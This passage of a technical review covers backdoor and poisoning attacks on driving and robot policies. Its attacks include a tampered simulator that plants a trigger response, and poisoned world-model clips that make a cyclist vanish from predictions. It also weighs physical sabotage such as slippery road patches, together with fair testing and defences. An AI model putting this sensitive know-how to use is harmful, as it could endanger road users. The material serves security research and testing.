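Daze doesn't require the attacker to see any rewards. It relies on the fact that acting at random goes badly in almost every useful task. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training, and if the policy responds with anything other than the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces its commands with random actions for a while. The car or robot then performs poorly, and the customer's reward function penalises it. The policy avoids this penalty by taking the chosen action, so it learns that this action is the best response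 to the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues emphasise that the simulator's underlying physics stay intact. Friction, mass and gravity keep their correct values, and every movement is one that the original simulator could have produced. What the attacker cuts is the link between the action the policy chooses and the action the simulator carries out. This still changes the transition function from the policy's point of view. With a finite set of actions A, the dynamics during the random phase are

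T'(s'|s,a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b T(s'|s,b)

The policy's action a has no effect, as in the copied observation attack described earlier. A developer who checked only the physical parameters would miss the attack. Daze must also change observations to show the trigger and mark the random phase, so it combines both kinds of attack.

They proved that, for tasks in which no optimal policy includes random actions, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears and is optimal for the original task when there is no trigger. Real training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The table shows results with PPO, averaged over five training runs per task. An action counts as a success if every part of it is within 0.2 of the attacker's choice.

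| Simulated task | Success after the trigger | Normal reward, tampered simulator | Normal reward, clean simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The normal reward fell by 5% in the intersection task and by 11% in the waiter task, and rose slightly in two others. A developer with only the tampered simulator would have no clean result to compare these rewards with. An older method that changes rewards succeeded 99.8% of the time at the intersection, but the robot's normal reward fell to 158.6, which a developer would be much more likely to notice. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time.

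The tampering affected a small share of the training. In the intersection task, the trigger appeared in about 1% of time steps, and the random phases took up another 2.3%. Over 2 million steps, that is roughly 20,000 steps with the trigger and 46,000 with random actions.

The intersection task is the closest to driving of any task in research on poisoned training environments. One small wheeled robot has to cross without hitting another, which follows a fixed policy. The crossing robot controls its speed and turning rate using images from a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours. Rathbun and colleagues trained its policy in a simulation that closely matched their test area, then transferred the policy to a real robot.

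The real robot avoided the other robot and crossed when the trigger was absent, but accelerated, hardly turned and crashed when the trigger was in view. The main results show speeds from two runs, one with the trigger and one without, and give no success rate for the physical robots. The table lists the intersection under "real world environments", but its 92.3% comes from simulation. The physical test shows that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to robot, but not how reliably. The move would be harder for a road car, because public roads differ from their simulations far more than a small walled test area does.

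Existing defences offer little help. Several require clean training data for comparison, which developers don't have if their only simulator is malicious. Developers also often add random disturbances to actions and images as part of domain randomisation, so an attacker could hide the tampering among them. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, though they admit that inspection can fail.

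Another check would be to record the states and commands from training and replay each command from its recorded state in an independent simulator. Steps on which the first simulator didn't apply the command would be easy to spot, as long as the developer had switched off any deliberate action noise. This check should work even if the physical parameters are all correct, but it requires a trustworthy second simulator.

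### A driving world model that erases a cyclist or motorcyclist

The same kind of backdoor is possible in a learned world model, where the transition function consists of network weights instead of program code. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked VaViM, an open-source model that predicts how a front-camera video will continue, in *BadDreamer*. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. VaVAM learned from recorded human driving, not by reinforcement learning, but a policy trained either way could depend on a world model like this.

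The attacker can add a few video clips to the data a developer uses to fine-tune VaViM, but cannot alter the planner's training data or the software in the car. Each poisoned clip shows an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet for four frames, then the same road without the rider for four more. The model learns to predict that this particular rider will vanish, while its predictions for other scenes stay normal.

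This attack does change the predicted transitions. The car's camera shows the rider correctly, but the model predicts a false future from that observation. The real transition function is unchanged, so a real rider would keep coming.

The table shows results for clips where the rider appears in all four input frames. A plan is unsafe if the car keeps going when it should slow down, stop or give way.

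| Poisoned share of fine-tuning clips | Model erases the rider | Planner keeps going | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Most of these percentages are multiples of 1.25% before rounding, which suggests a test set of about 80 clips. Even with so few clips, the difference between 12.5% and 86.2% is much too large to be chance. With 5% poisoning, the planner kept going in about 93% of the clips in which the model had erased the rider. This supports Shuai and colleagues' view that the false prediction causes the unsafe plan.

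Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the backdoor. On clean clips, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on both video realism and the accuracy of planned paths. However, the backdoor was less selective than the attacker would want. A rider in blue clothes produced the full failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. A developer who tested the model with many different cyclists might notice that some disappear.

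Shuai and colleagues used an open-loop test, in which the planner proposes a path for a recorded clip but the recording continues regardless. They did not measure collisions in closed loop, where the car's movements affect what its camera shows next. A real car makes a new plan several times a second. The rider would still be in view each time and could trigger the backdoor again, but would also look larger and closer than in many of the poisoned clips. When the test included clips that showed the rider in only some of the input frames, the full failure rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. A closed-loop test might therefore show repeated failures or a late but successful stop. The researchers also edited the rider into the video, so nobody has yet tested the backdoor with a real person on a real road.

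### Changing what a video generator produces

An attacker can also make a world model produce false scenes without changing its weights. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate driving videos from a detailed road map and boxes that mark the positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Developers can use such videos as extra training data. The attack, PhysCond-WMA, still requires full access to the model's weights.

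The diffusion models generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The attack first keeps the video close to a normal one, then pushes it gradually towards the attacker's target. In one example, a green traffic light turned red, and in another, a vehicle changed speed and disappeared.

The attack changes the model's output but not its learned rule for predicting the future. It is less clear where the attacker intervenes. Guo and colleagues define the attack as a small change to the map and box inputs, but their equations add that change to the model's calculations at each noise-removal step. An attacker who can only edit a map file might not be able to reproduce the result.

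Guo and colleagues report a success rate of up to 0.55 for targeted attacks, based on human ratings of DriveDreamer2 videos. When GPT-5 rated the videos, the rate was 0.30. On the older DriveDreamer, the rate was 0.41 with human raters and 0.19 with GPT-5. The researchers say GPT-5's rates were lower because it missed changes that develop over several frames.

Both numbers are based on raters' scores of how badly the video had deteriorated in three respects: whether they could recognise the objects, whether the motion made sense, and whether the driving was appropriate. An average score above 0.5 counted as a success. A strange video could count as a successful targeted attack without showing the attacker's target, so neither number measures how often the target appeared. The study also gives no rate for videos without an attack, some of which might have exceeded the threshold.

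The effects on other driving software were small. An object detector's average precision was 30.4 when 800 frames from attacked videos were added to its training data, compared with 31.7 when clean DriveDreamer2 videos were added. In an open-loop planning test with DriveDreamer, the average path error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. The collision rate therefore rose by more than a quarter, but this is only four more collisions per 10,000 planned paths. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell whether the attack caused the extra collisions. The study did not include a closed-loop driving test.

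### Closed-loop attacks on agents with world models

The closed-loop results for agents that use world models come from games and simulated robots, not driving. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises in the futures the model predicts. WMAttack alters the images that the trained agent receives, so it is an observation attack. Despite its name, it leaves the world model's weights and the environment's dynamics unchanged.

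WMAttack introduces a search for the strongest attack, choosing among several known methods, including PhysCond-WMA, and adjusting settings such as the size of the change. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, then refines them according to how much reward the agent loses. On 26 Atari games, the average normalised loss was 1.034, compared with 0.446 for randomly chosen settings. On 20 simulated control tasks, it was 0.682, compared with 0.352. WMAttack also took longer, at 106 minutes instead of 73 on Atari and 120 instead of 59 on the control tasks.

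A false image gives the world model a false starting point, so it mispredicts the real situation even though its transition rule is unchanged. In driving, for example, a false image might make a lorry appear 10 metres too far away, and the model would then correctly predict the movement of a lorry in the wrong place. The results are strong evidence that agents with world models are sensitive to false images. They provide little evidence about what happens if the world model has learned the wrong dynamics, and no direct evidence about driving.

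### How tampering could reach a car on the road

If a driving policy does not use a simulator or world model while it drives, tampering with either one after training cannot change its behaviour. Environment poisoning and Daze become threats again only when the developer fine-tunes the policy or trains a new version. Many developers update their software regularly, so this protection may not last long, but the attacker has to act before the update and cannot react to a particular journey.

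A car that plans with a world model is more exposed, because a new version of the model can change the car's behaviour even if the planner stays the same. The BadDreamer experiment does not quite test this case, because Shuai and colleagues poisoned the world model before they used it to train the planner on clean driving data. The planner had therefore adapted to the poisoned model. If a developer connected a finished planner to a poisoned model for the first time, the two might be less compatible, and the failure rate could be higher or lower.

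Tampering with the simulator used for testing could hide a finished policy's weaknesses without changing the policy. If an attacker fixes the grip in the test simulator at 0.8, the car in the earlier braking example always stops in time and passes, although it would hit the obstacle on a real road with a grip of 0.6. The attacker would need to change only one number and would not need any knowledge of the policy. None of the studies above tested this attack, although it could affect every policy that a developer approves with that simulator.

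Backdoors also change what the attacker has to do on the road. Making a car slide normally requires reducing its grip at the right place and time, but if the driving policy has a backdoor, showing the car the trigger may be enough, even on a dry road. The difficult part is then getting the attacker's simulator or video clips accepted into the software supply chain. So far, the evidence that such an attack can cause a physical crash comes from a small robot at a model intersection. No study has shown such a crash with a full-sized car, or a simulated one with a road-driving policy in a closed-loop simulation.

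## Judging a dynamics attack: fair tests and physical feasibility

Every policy crashes if the road is slippery enough, so a crash under changed dynamics shows a weakness in a policy only if another policy would have avoided it on the same road. A tester also has to check whether anybody could produce those dynamics outside a simulator. An attack may pass only one of these tests. A saboteur could perhaps ice over a whole bend, but every policy might crash there. A friction change of exactly 7% might expose a real weakness that nobody could exploit.

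### Regret against a policy suited to the changed road

Regret measures how much better the best policy would have done. For a tested policy π, a changed transition function T' and a starting state s_0, it is

Regret(π, T') = V*(s_0, T') − V^π(s_0, T')

V^π is the tested policy's value on the changed road, and V* is the value of a policy optimised for that road. If regret is zero, no other policy would have done better, however bad the crash was.

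The drop in a policy's score after an attack reflects both the difficulty of the road and the weakness of the policy. Suppose an attack lowers the best achievable score from 100 to 70 and the tested policy's score from 95 to 40. The tested policy loses 55 points, but even the best policy loses 30. Only the other 25 points count against the tested policy. They are the increase in its regret (the gap between its score and the best achievable score), which grows from 5 to 30.

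Regret also depends on where the test starts. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a road with a grip of 0.6 hits an obstacle that its sensor detects 30 metres ahead. If the test starts at the moment of detection and the car has no room to steer around the obstacle, full braking is the best response and regret is zero. If the test starts 200 metres earlier, a policy suited to the road would approach at 18.8 m/s or less and stop in time, so the same crash produces a large regret.

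*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that finds all the safe paths a car could take from different starting times. A tester could use the same idea to find the last moment at which a crash was still avoidable. With a grip of 0.6, the car has to start braking 34 metres from the obstacle, 0.2 seconds before the policy did. With a grip of 0.1, it has to start 204 metres away, almost nine seconds before the policy did. It is reasonable to expect a policy to react 0.2 seconds sooner, but not to brake almost nine seconds sooner for an obstacle it cannot yet detect.

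A policy optimised for the changed road has an unfair advantage because it has advance information about the change. In the earlier example, ice with a grip of 0.05 starts 50 metres before the bend. A car that enters the ice at 7 m/s can get round the bend, and slowing to that speed from 20 m/s on dry asphalt takes only about 22 metres. The optimised policy would therefore avoid the crash, but a car that cannot detect black ice has no reason to slow down.

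A fairer comparison is with the best policy that receives the same observations and does not know which roads are icy. Suppose the car loses 1 point for the time it takes to slow down for the bend and 100 points for a crash. If the bend is icy on one drive in 1,000, slowing down every time loses 1 point per drive and prevents an average loss of only 0.1, so the best uninformed policy keeps its speed and also crashes on the ice. If the bend is icy on one drive in 50, slowing down prevents an average loss of 2 points, and a policy that doesn't slow down has a real weakness. Hostile attacks have no natural rate of occurrence, so the tester has to state what rate the policy should be prepared for.

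### Practical stand-ins for the best policy

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic drive, so testers need a substitute for it. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a collision avoidable if the same driving system would have avoided it with different settings in its path planner. They compared two search methods. One finds a collision and then looks for settings that prevent it, while the other looks for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the two-stage search found none. This is because the two-stage search can settle on a collision so severe that no settings prevent it.

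A search for dangerous friction values could have the same problem. A search for only the worst crash will tend towards the lowest friction allowed. A tester should instead search for conditions in which the tested policy crashes and a reference policy does not.

A neural policy has no planner settings to adjust, but a developer could retrain it under the changed dynamics. If the retrained policy avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable. A retrained policy that still crashes doesn't show the crash was unavoidable, because training may have failed to find a good policy. Wang (2023) checks more directly by calculating a collision-free path for scenarios in which the tested vehicle crashed. For a dynamics attack, this calculation has to use the altered grip, since a path that works on dry asphalt may be impossible on a wet road.

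In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object to the definition by Calò and colleagues because a crash can result from faulty logic that no settings would correct. They instead compare the tested system with the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) model of a careful human driver. After perceiving a hazard, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes. If the driver avoids the collision, the tested system should too.

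Tran and colleagues applied the careful-driver model to oncoming vehicles that make a U-turn or swerve around an obstacle. They tested Autoware, a version of Autoware with a safety shield, and six end-to-end driving agents based on neural networks. Autoware and the six agents showed weaknesses in scenarios where the modeled driver would have avoided a collision. The modeled driver only brakes, so steering might still prevent a collision that braking cannot.

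The same driver could serve as a reference on slippery roads. Suppose an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The driver covers 23 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 37 metres, enough to stop if the grip is at least 0.55. By this standard, a policy that crashes at a grip of 0.6 has failed a fair test, but a crash at 0.5 doesn't count as a failure because the driver would crash too. The standard is lenient for a machine that reacts quickly. If the obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, the careful driver would crash even on dry asphalt, while the car in the braking example would stop in time.

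JAMA divides the conditions a test should cover into perception, traffic and vehicle disturbances. Vehicle disturbances include those from the road surface and weight distribution. UN Regulation No. 157 and ISO 34502 have adopted this approach, so a test of changed friction clearly fits existing safety procedures. Tran and colleagues varied only the traffic.

### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

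Reward-preserving attacks, a method from January 2026, build a similar fairness condition into the adversary. The condition uses Q*(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The adversary may use an attack only if

Q*_attack(s,a) ≥ (1 − α) Q*_worst(s,a) + α Q*_normal(s,a)

Q*_normal is the value without an attack, Q*_worst is the value under the most harmful attack in the budget, and Q*_attack is the value under the attack being judged. Each value assumes a policy that is optimal for those conditions. The setting α is the share of the gap between Q*_worst and Q*_normal that must remain achievable under the attack. If Q*_normal is 100, Q*_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, Q*_attack must be at least 68. An α of 0 allows every attack in the budget, while an α of 1 allows only attacks that an optimal policy can offset completely.

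The condition applies separately to each state and action. The method's developers give the example of a narrow bridge, where a disturbance that would be harmless elsewhere leaves no way to recover. For a car, the adversary could lower the grip a lot on a wide straight road but only a little in a tight bend.

If the dynamics are known, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the value of every action under the normal dynamics, then under the worst dynamics in the budget.
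2. Combine the two values into the threshold given above.
3. Allow the largest possible change in every state.
4. Recalculate the values under the worst dynamics within the current limits. Lower the limit wherever the value is below the threshold, and raise it elsewhere.
5. Repeat, adjusting the limits much more slowly than the values.

This process produces limits that satisfy the condition, but they may not be the largest possible. The developers illustrated it with dynamics attacks in a small grid world, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 point if it enters certain cells.

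For larger tasks, the algorithm splits each attack into a direction and a size. A neural network estimates how much reward remains achievable at each of 40 sizes, and the algorithm picks the largest size whose estimate meets the threshold. It then draws the actual size at random so that 99% of attacks stay within this limit. The optimal policies in the definition are unknown, so the algorithm uses a slightly older copy of the policy being trained instead.

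The developers formulated this version for dynamics attacks but tested it only with observation attacks, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They trained a policy for 20 million steps without an adversary, then for another 30 million with one. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results across a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed size did well against that size but poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes helped, but those policies still received less reward than the one trained with an α of 0.6, which also did better without an attack. The experiments used three training runs per setting and did not include a driving task.

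The practical version suits training better than it suits judging a finished policy. It uses a copy of the policy to estimate what is achievable, so it tends to exclude the conditions a tester wants to find, where this policy fails but a better one would succeed.

The choice of budget also matters. The developers proved that if the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving attack only shrinks all the values by the same factor. With a minimum value of 0 and an α of 0.6, actions worth 10 and 5 points become worth 6 and 3. The best action stays the same, so the policy has nothing new to learn.

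### Why perturbation budgets are hard to compare

In TORCS, Pan and colleagues let their observation attacks change each pixel by 0.05 or 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let their dynamics attack change friction and bump size by 10%. These limits have no common unit, so a reader cannot tell which attack had more freedom.

Even the budgets of two observation attacks can be hard to compare. The main HalfCheetah tests limited the change to an L2 distance of 0.3. Spread evenly, that allows a change of 0.07 in each of the robot's 17 observed numbers, but it would allow only 0.001 in each of the 84,672 numbers in a TORCS observation. Fan and colleagues applied a limit of 0.05 to speeds, distances and directions in SUMO. If a value of 1 represents 100 metres, that limit allows an error of 5 metres.

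Expressing both budgets as percentages does not make them comparable. In the braking example, the car crashes if grip falls by about 15%, or if the true distance to the obstacle is about 15% less than the sensor reports. A damp road could easily reduce grip that much, but a good distance sensor should never be that wrong.

Researchers could make attacks comparable by reporting three things alongside the budget:

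- **Induced loss.** This is the increase in crash rate or regret for the same policy, from the same starting positions. A random change of the same size should serve as a baseline. For a targeted attack, researchers should report how often the chosen outcome occurs, because a car that makes an unwanted detour may lose hardly any reward.
- **Detectability.** This is the chance that a given detector notices the attack, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Suppose grip on dry roads averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A detector that reacts to a grip of 0.72 would then raise a false alarm on about one ordinary road in 18.
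- **Attacker cost.** This includes access, computation, materials and time at the scene. One of the black-box observation attacks by Pan and colleagues needed 14,112 queries for a single image, and a faster version needed about 1,200 to 6,100. The search for road conditions needs a complete drive for each attempt, but the attacker does not have to calculate anything once the car is on the altered road.

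With these measures, a tester could look for the cheapest change of each kind that makes half of all drives end in a crash.

### Studies that attack one driving policy both ways

Pan and colleagues attacked TORCS driving agents by changing the agents' observations and by changing the road, but reported the results in ways that prevent a direct comparison of the two kinds of attack.

| | Observation attacks | Dynamics attack |
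|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel | 10% of friction and bump size |
| Reported harm | Lost reward, with collisions shown separately for two attacks | Distance to a target state |
| Effect of random changes | Almost none | Nearly as close to the target as the learned search |

The motorway experiments by Schott, Hajri and Lamprier come closer to a common unit, because a budget of 1 metre means the same whether the attack moves the surrounding vehicles or falsifies their reported positions. The researchers used both attacks to compare two kinds of training.

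*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) trains a driving policy against an adversary that disturbs both the observed state and the dynamics. This is useful for training, since a real car may face a wet road and a dirty camera at the same time. To find out which disturbance causes a failure, a tester would have to repeat the drive with each one switched off. Four runs from the same starting position would be enough for one scenario: one with neither disturbance, one with each alone, and one with both.

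### Whether changing the road is the more realistic attack

Pan and colleagues argue that dynamics attacks are the more realistic risk because they need no access to the car's software. This distinguishes them from attacks that alter pixels inside that software, but not from painted roads or printed patches, which need no electronic access either. Pan and colleagues' summary table lists the dynamics attack as physical and every observation attack as non-physical, but omits the printed patch they tested on a real robot. The argument also fails for dynamics attacks that begin with a tampered simulator, which do require access to software.

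An attacker could change the surface of a public road, but would find it hard to control the grip precisely. Suppose a car takes the 100-metre bend at a steady 20 m/s, with 1.5 metres between its wheels and the outer edge. The car crosses the edge after about 34 metres if the grip is 0.3 throughout the bend, after 28 metres if it is 0.25, and after 46 metres if it is 0.35. An attacker who aims for 0.3 but can control the grip only to within 0.05 could therefore miss a chosen marker post by 12 metres. The error would probably be larger in practice, because grip also depends on temperature, the car's tyres and how many vehicles have already driven over the patch.

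The attacker would also have to treat a large area, about 120 square metres for a patch 34 metres long and one lane wide. If the patch is only 5 metres long, the car crosses it in a quarter of a second and drifts about 3 centimetres towards the edge. It leaves the patch with a sideways speed of roughly 0.3 m/s, which a policy can easily correct on dry asphalt.

A large slippery area would endanger every vehicle that passes, so other drivers would probably report it or crash on it first. This is a major disadvantage compared with a printed pattern that people ignore but that misleads one neural network. A selective attack would change the grip just enough to make the targeted policy fail, while other drivers coped. The search for such small changes in the TORCS experiment was not clearly successful.

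Tampering with the car's load or tyres would avoid the problem of other traffic, but it requires physical access to the car, and anyone with that access could damage the brakes instead. Extra weight affects cornering mainly if it sits high, and even then the effect may be too small to matter. A van with wheels 1.6 metres apart and its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the road tips over at a sideways acceleration of about 1 g. Raising the centre of mass to 1.1 metres lowers this to 0.73 g, which is still well above the 0.41 g required to take the bend at 20 m/s.

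A hostile driver is the most practical of these attackers. They can choose one victim, react to its movements and leave afterwards, and they don't need to know the road's grip to within a few per cent. However, they risk being injured or identified.

### What the car's own safety systems would absorb

A simulated policy often controls the wheels more directly than driving software does in a real car. Real anti-lock brakes, for example, briefly release the pressure when a wheel is about to lock, so the car can still steer. They cannot add grip, and the stopping distances given earlier already assume that the tyres use all the grip available, so anti-lock brakes would not shorten them. But a simulator without such brakes may exaggerate the danger. If locked wheels provide 20% less grip, a car on a surface with a grip of 0.6 needs 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 34.

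Electronic stability control can prevent a spin or excessive wheelspin, but the maximum speed in a bend still depends on grip. At a grip of 0.3, no control system can hold a car in the 100-metre bend at more than about 17 m/s. Safety systems should prevent many failures caused by clumsy commands on a slippery road, but few caused by entering a bend too fast. The drifting study, for example, shows how a policy loses control of a sliding car, but a normal car's stability control would try to stop the slide before it developed.

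Estimating friction could help a policy slow down before it reaches a slippery patch. A car can estimate grip by comparing the force on its tyres with how much they slip, but gentle driving gives little information about the maximum grip. Outside temperature, rain sensors and warnings from other vehicles can give earlier clues, though these work better for a winter storm than for a patch someone has just put down on a warm day. If the policy relies on an estimate of grip, an attacker can also falsify that estimate, which is an observation attack rather than a dynamics attack.

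Driving software can include further safeguards. In *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Lohrasbi (2025) combined a learned policy with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that adjusts throttle and brake commands before they become unsafe. In a simulator with realistic vehicle dynamics, the combination improved safety under disturbances, adversarial inputs and high-risk manoeuvres. Testers should include every system between the policy and the wheels, because testing the policy alone would leave out this protection.

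### Evidence from physical vehicles

Demontis and colleagues reviewed six attacks on driving tasks in 2021 and found that nobody had tested any of them on a real vehicle. They suggest cost as a possible reason, since an autonomous vehicle usually costs more than $20,000. They recommend tests on real cars, or on very close models that include the full system. They cite a study in which fooling the object detector alone was not enough to change the output of the car's whole detection pipeline. Similarly, low grip could matter less on a car with anti-lock brakes and stability control than in a simulator without them.

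Their survey also found no research on the security of reinforcement learning in the control stage, where the car carries out its planned movements. This gap matters for dynamics attacks because a change in grip, brakes or steering affects that stage directly.

The later experiments with small vehicles described above provide only indirect evidence. False observations caused one wheeled robot to fail, and a backdoor caused another to fail. The one-eighth-scale racing car had to cope with different levels of grip, but no adversary chose them.

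A scaled car would be a cheap way to test changed dynamics directly. Researchers could measure the grip of several floor coverings, use an adversarial search to choose where to place them, and compare the results with those from random placements and from a careful reference driver. The results would not carry over exactly to a full-sized car. In a one-eighth-scale version of the 100-metre bend, a speed of 7.1 m/s requires the same grip as 20 m/s does at full size. During a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the small car travels 1.4 metres, which is equivalent to 11 metres at full size, while the full-sized car travels only 4. Unless the researchers shorten the delay to match the scale, the test will exaggerate the harm from slow brakes almost threefold.
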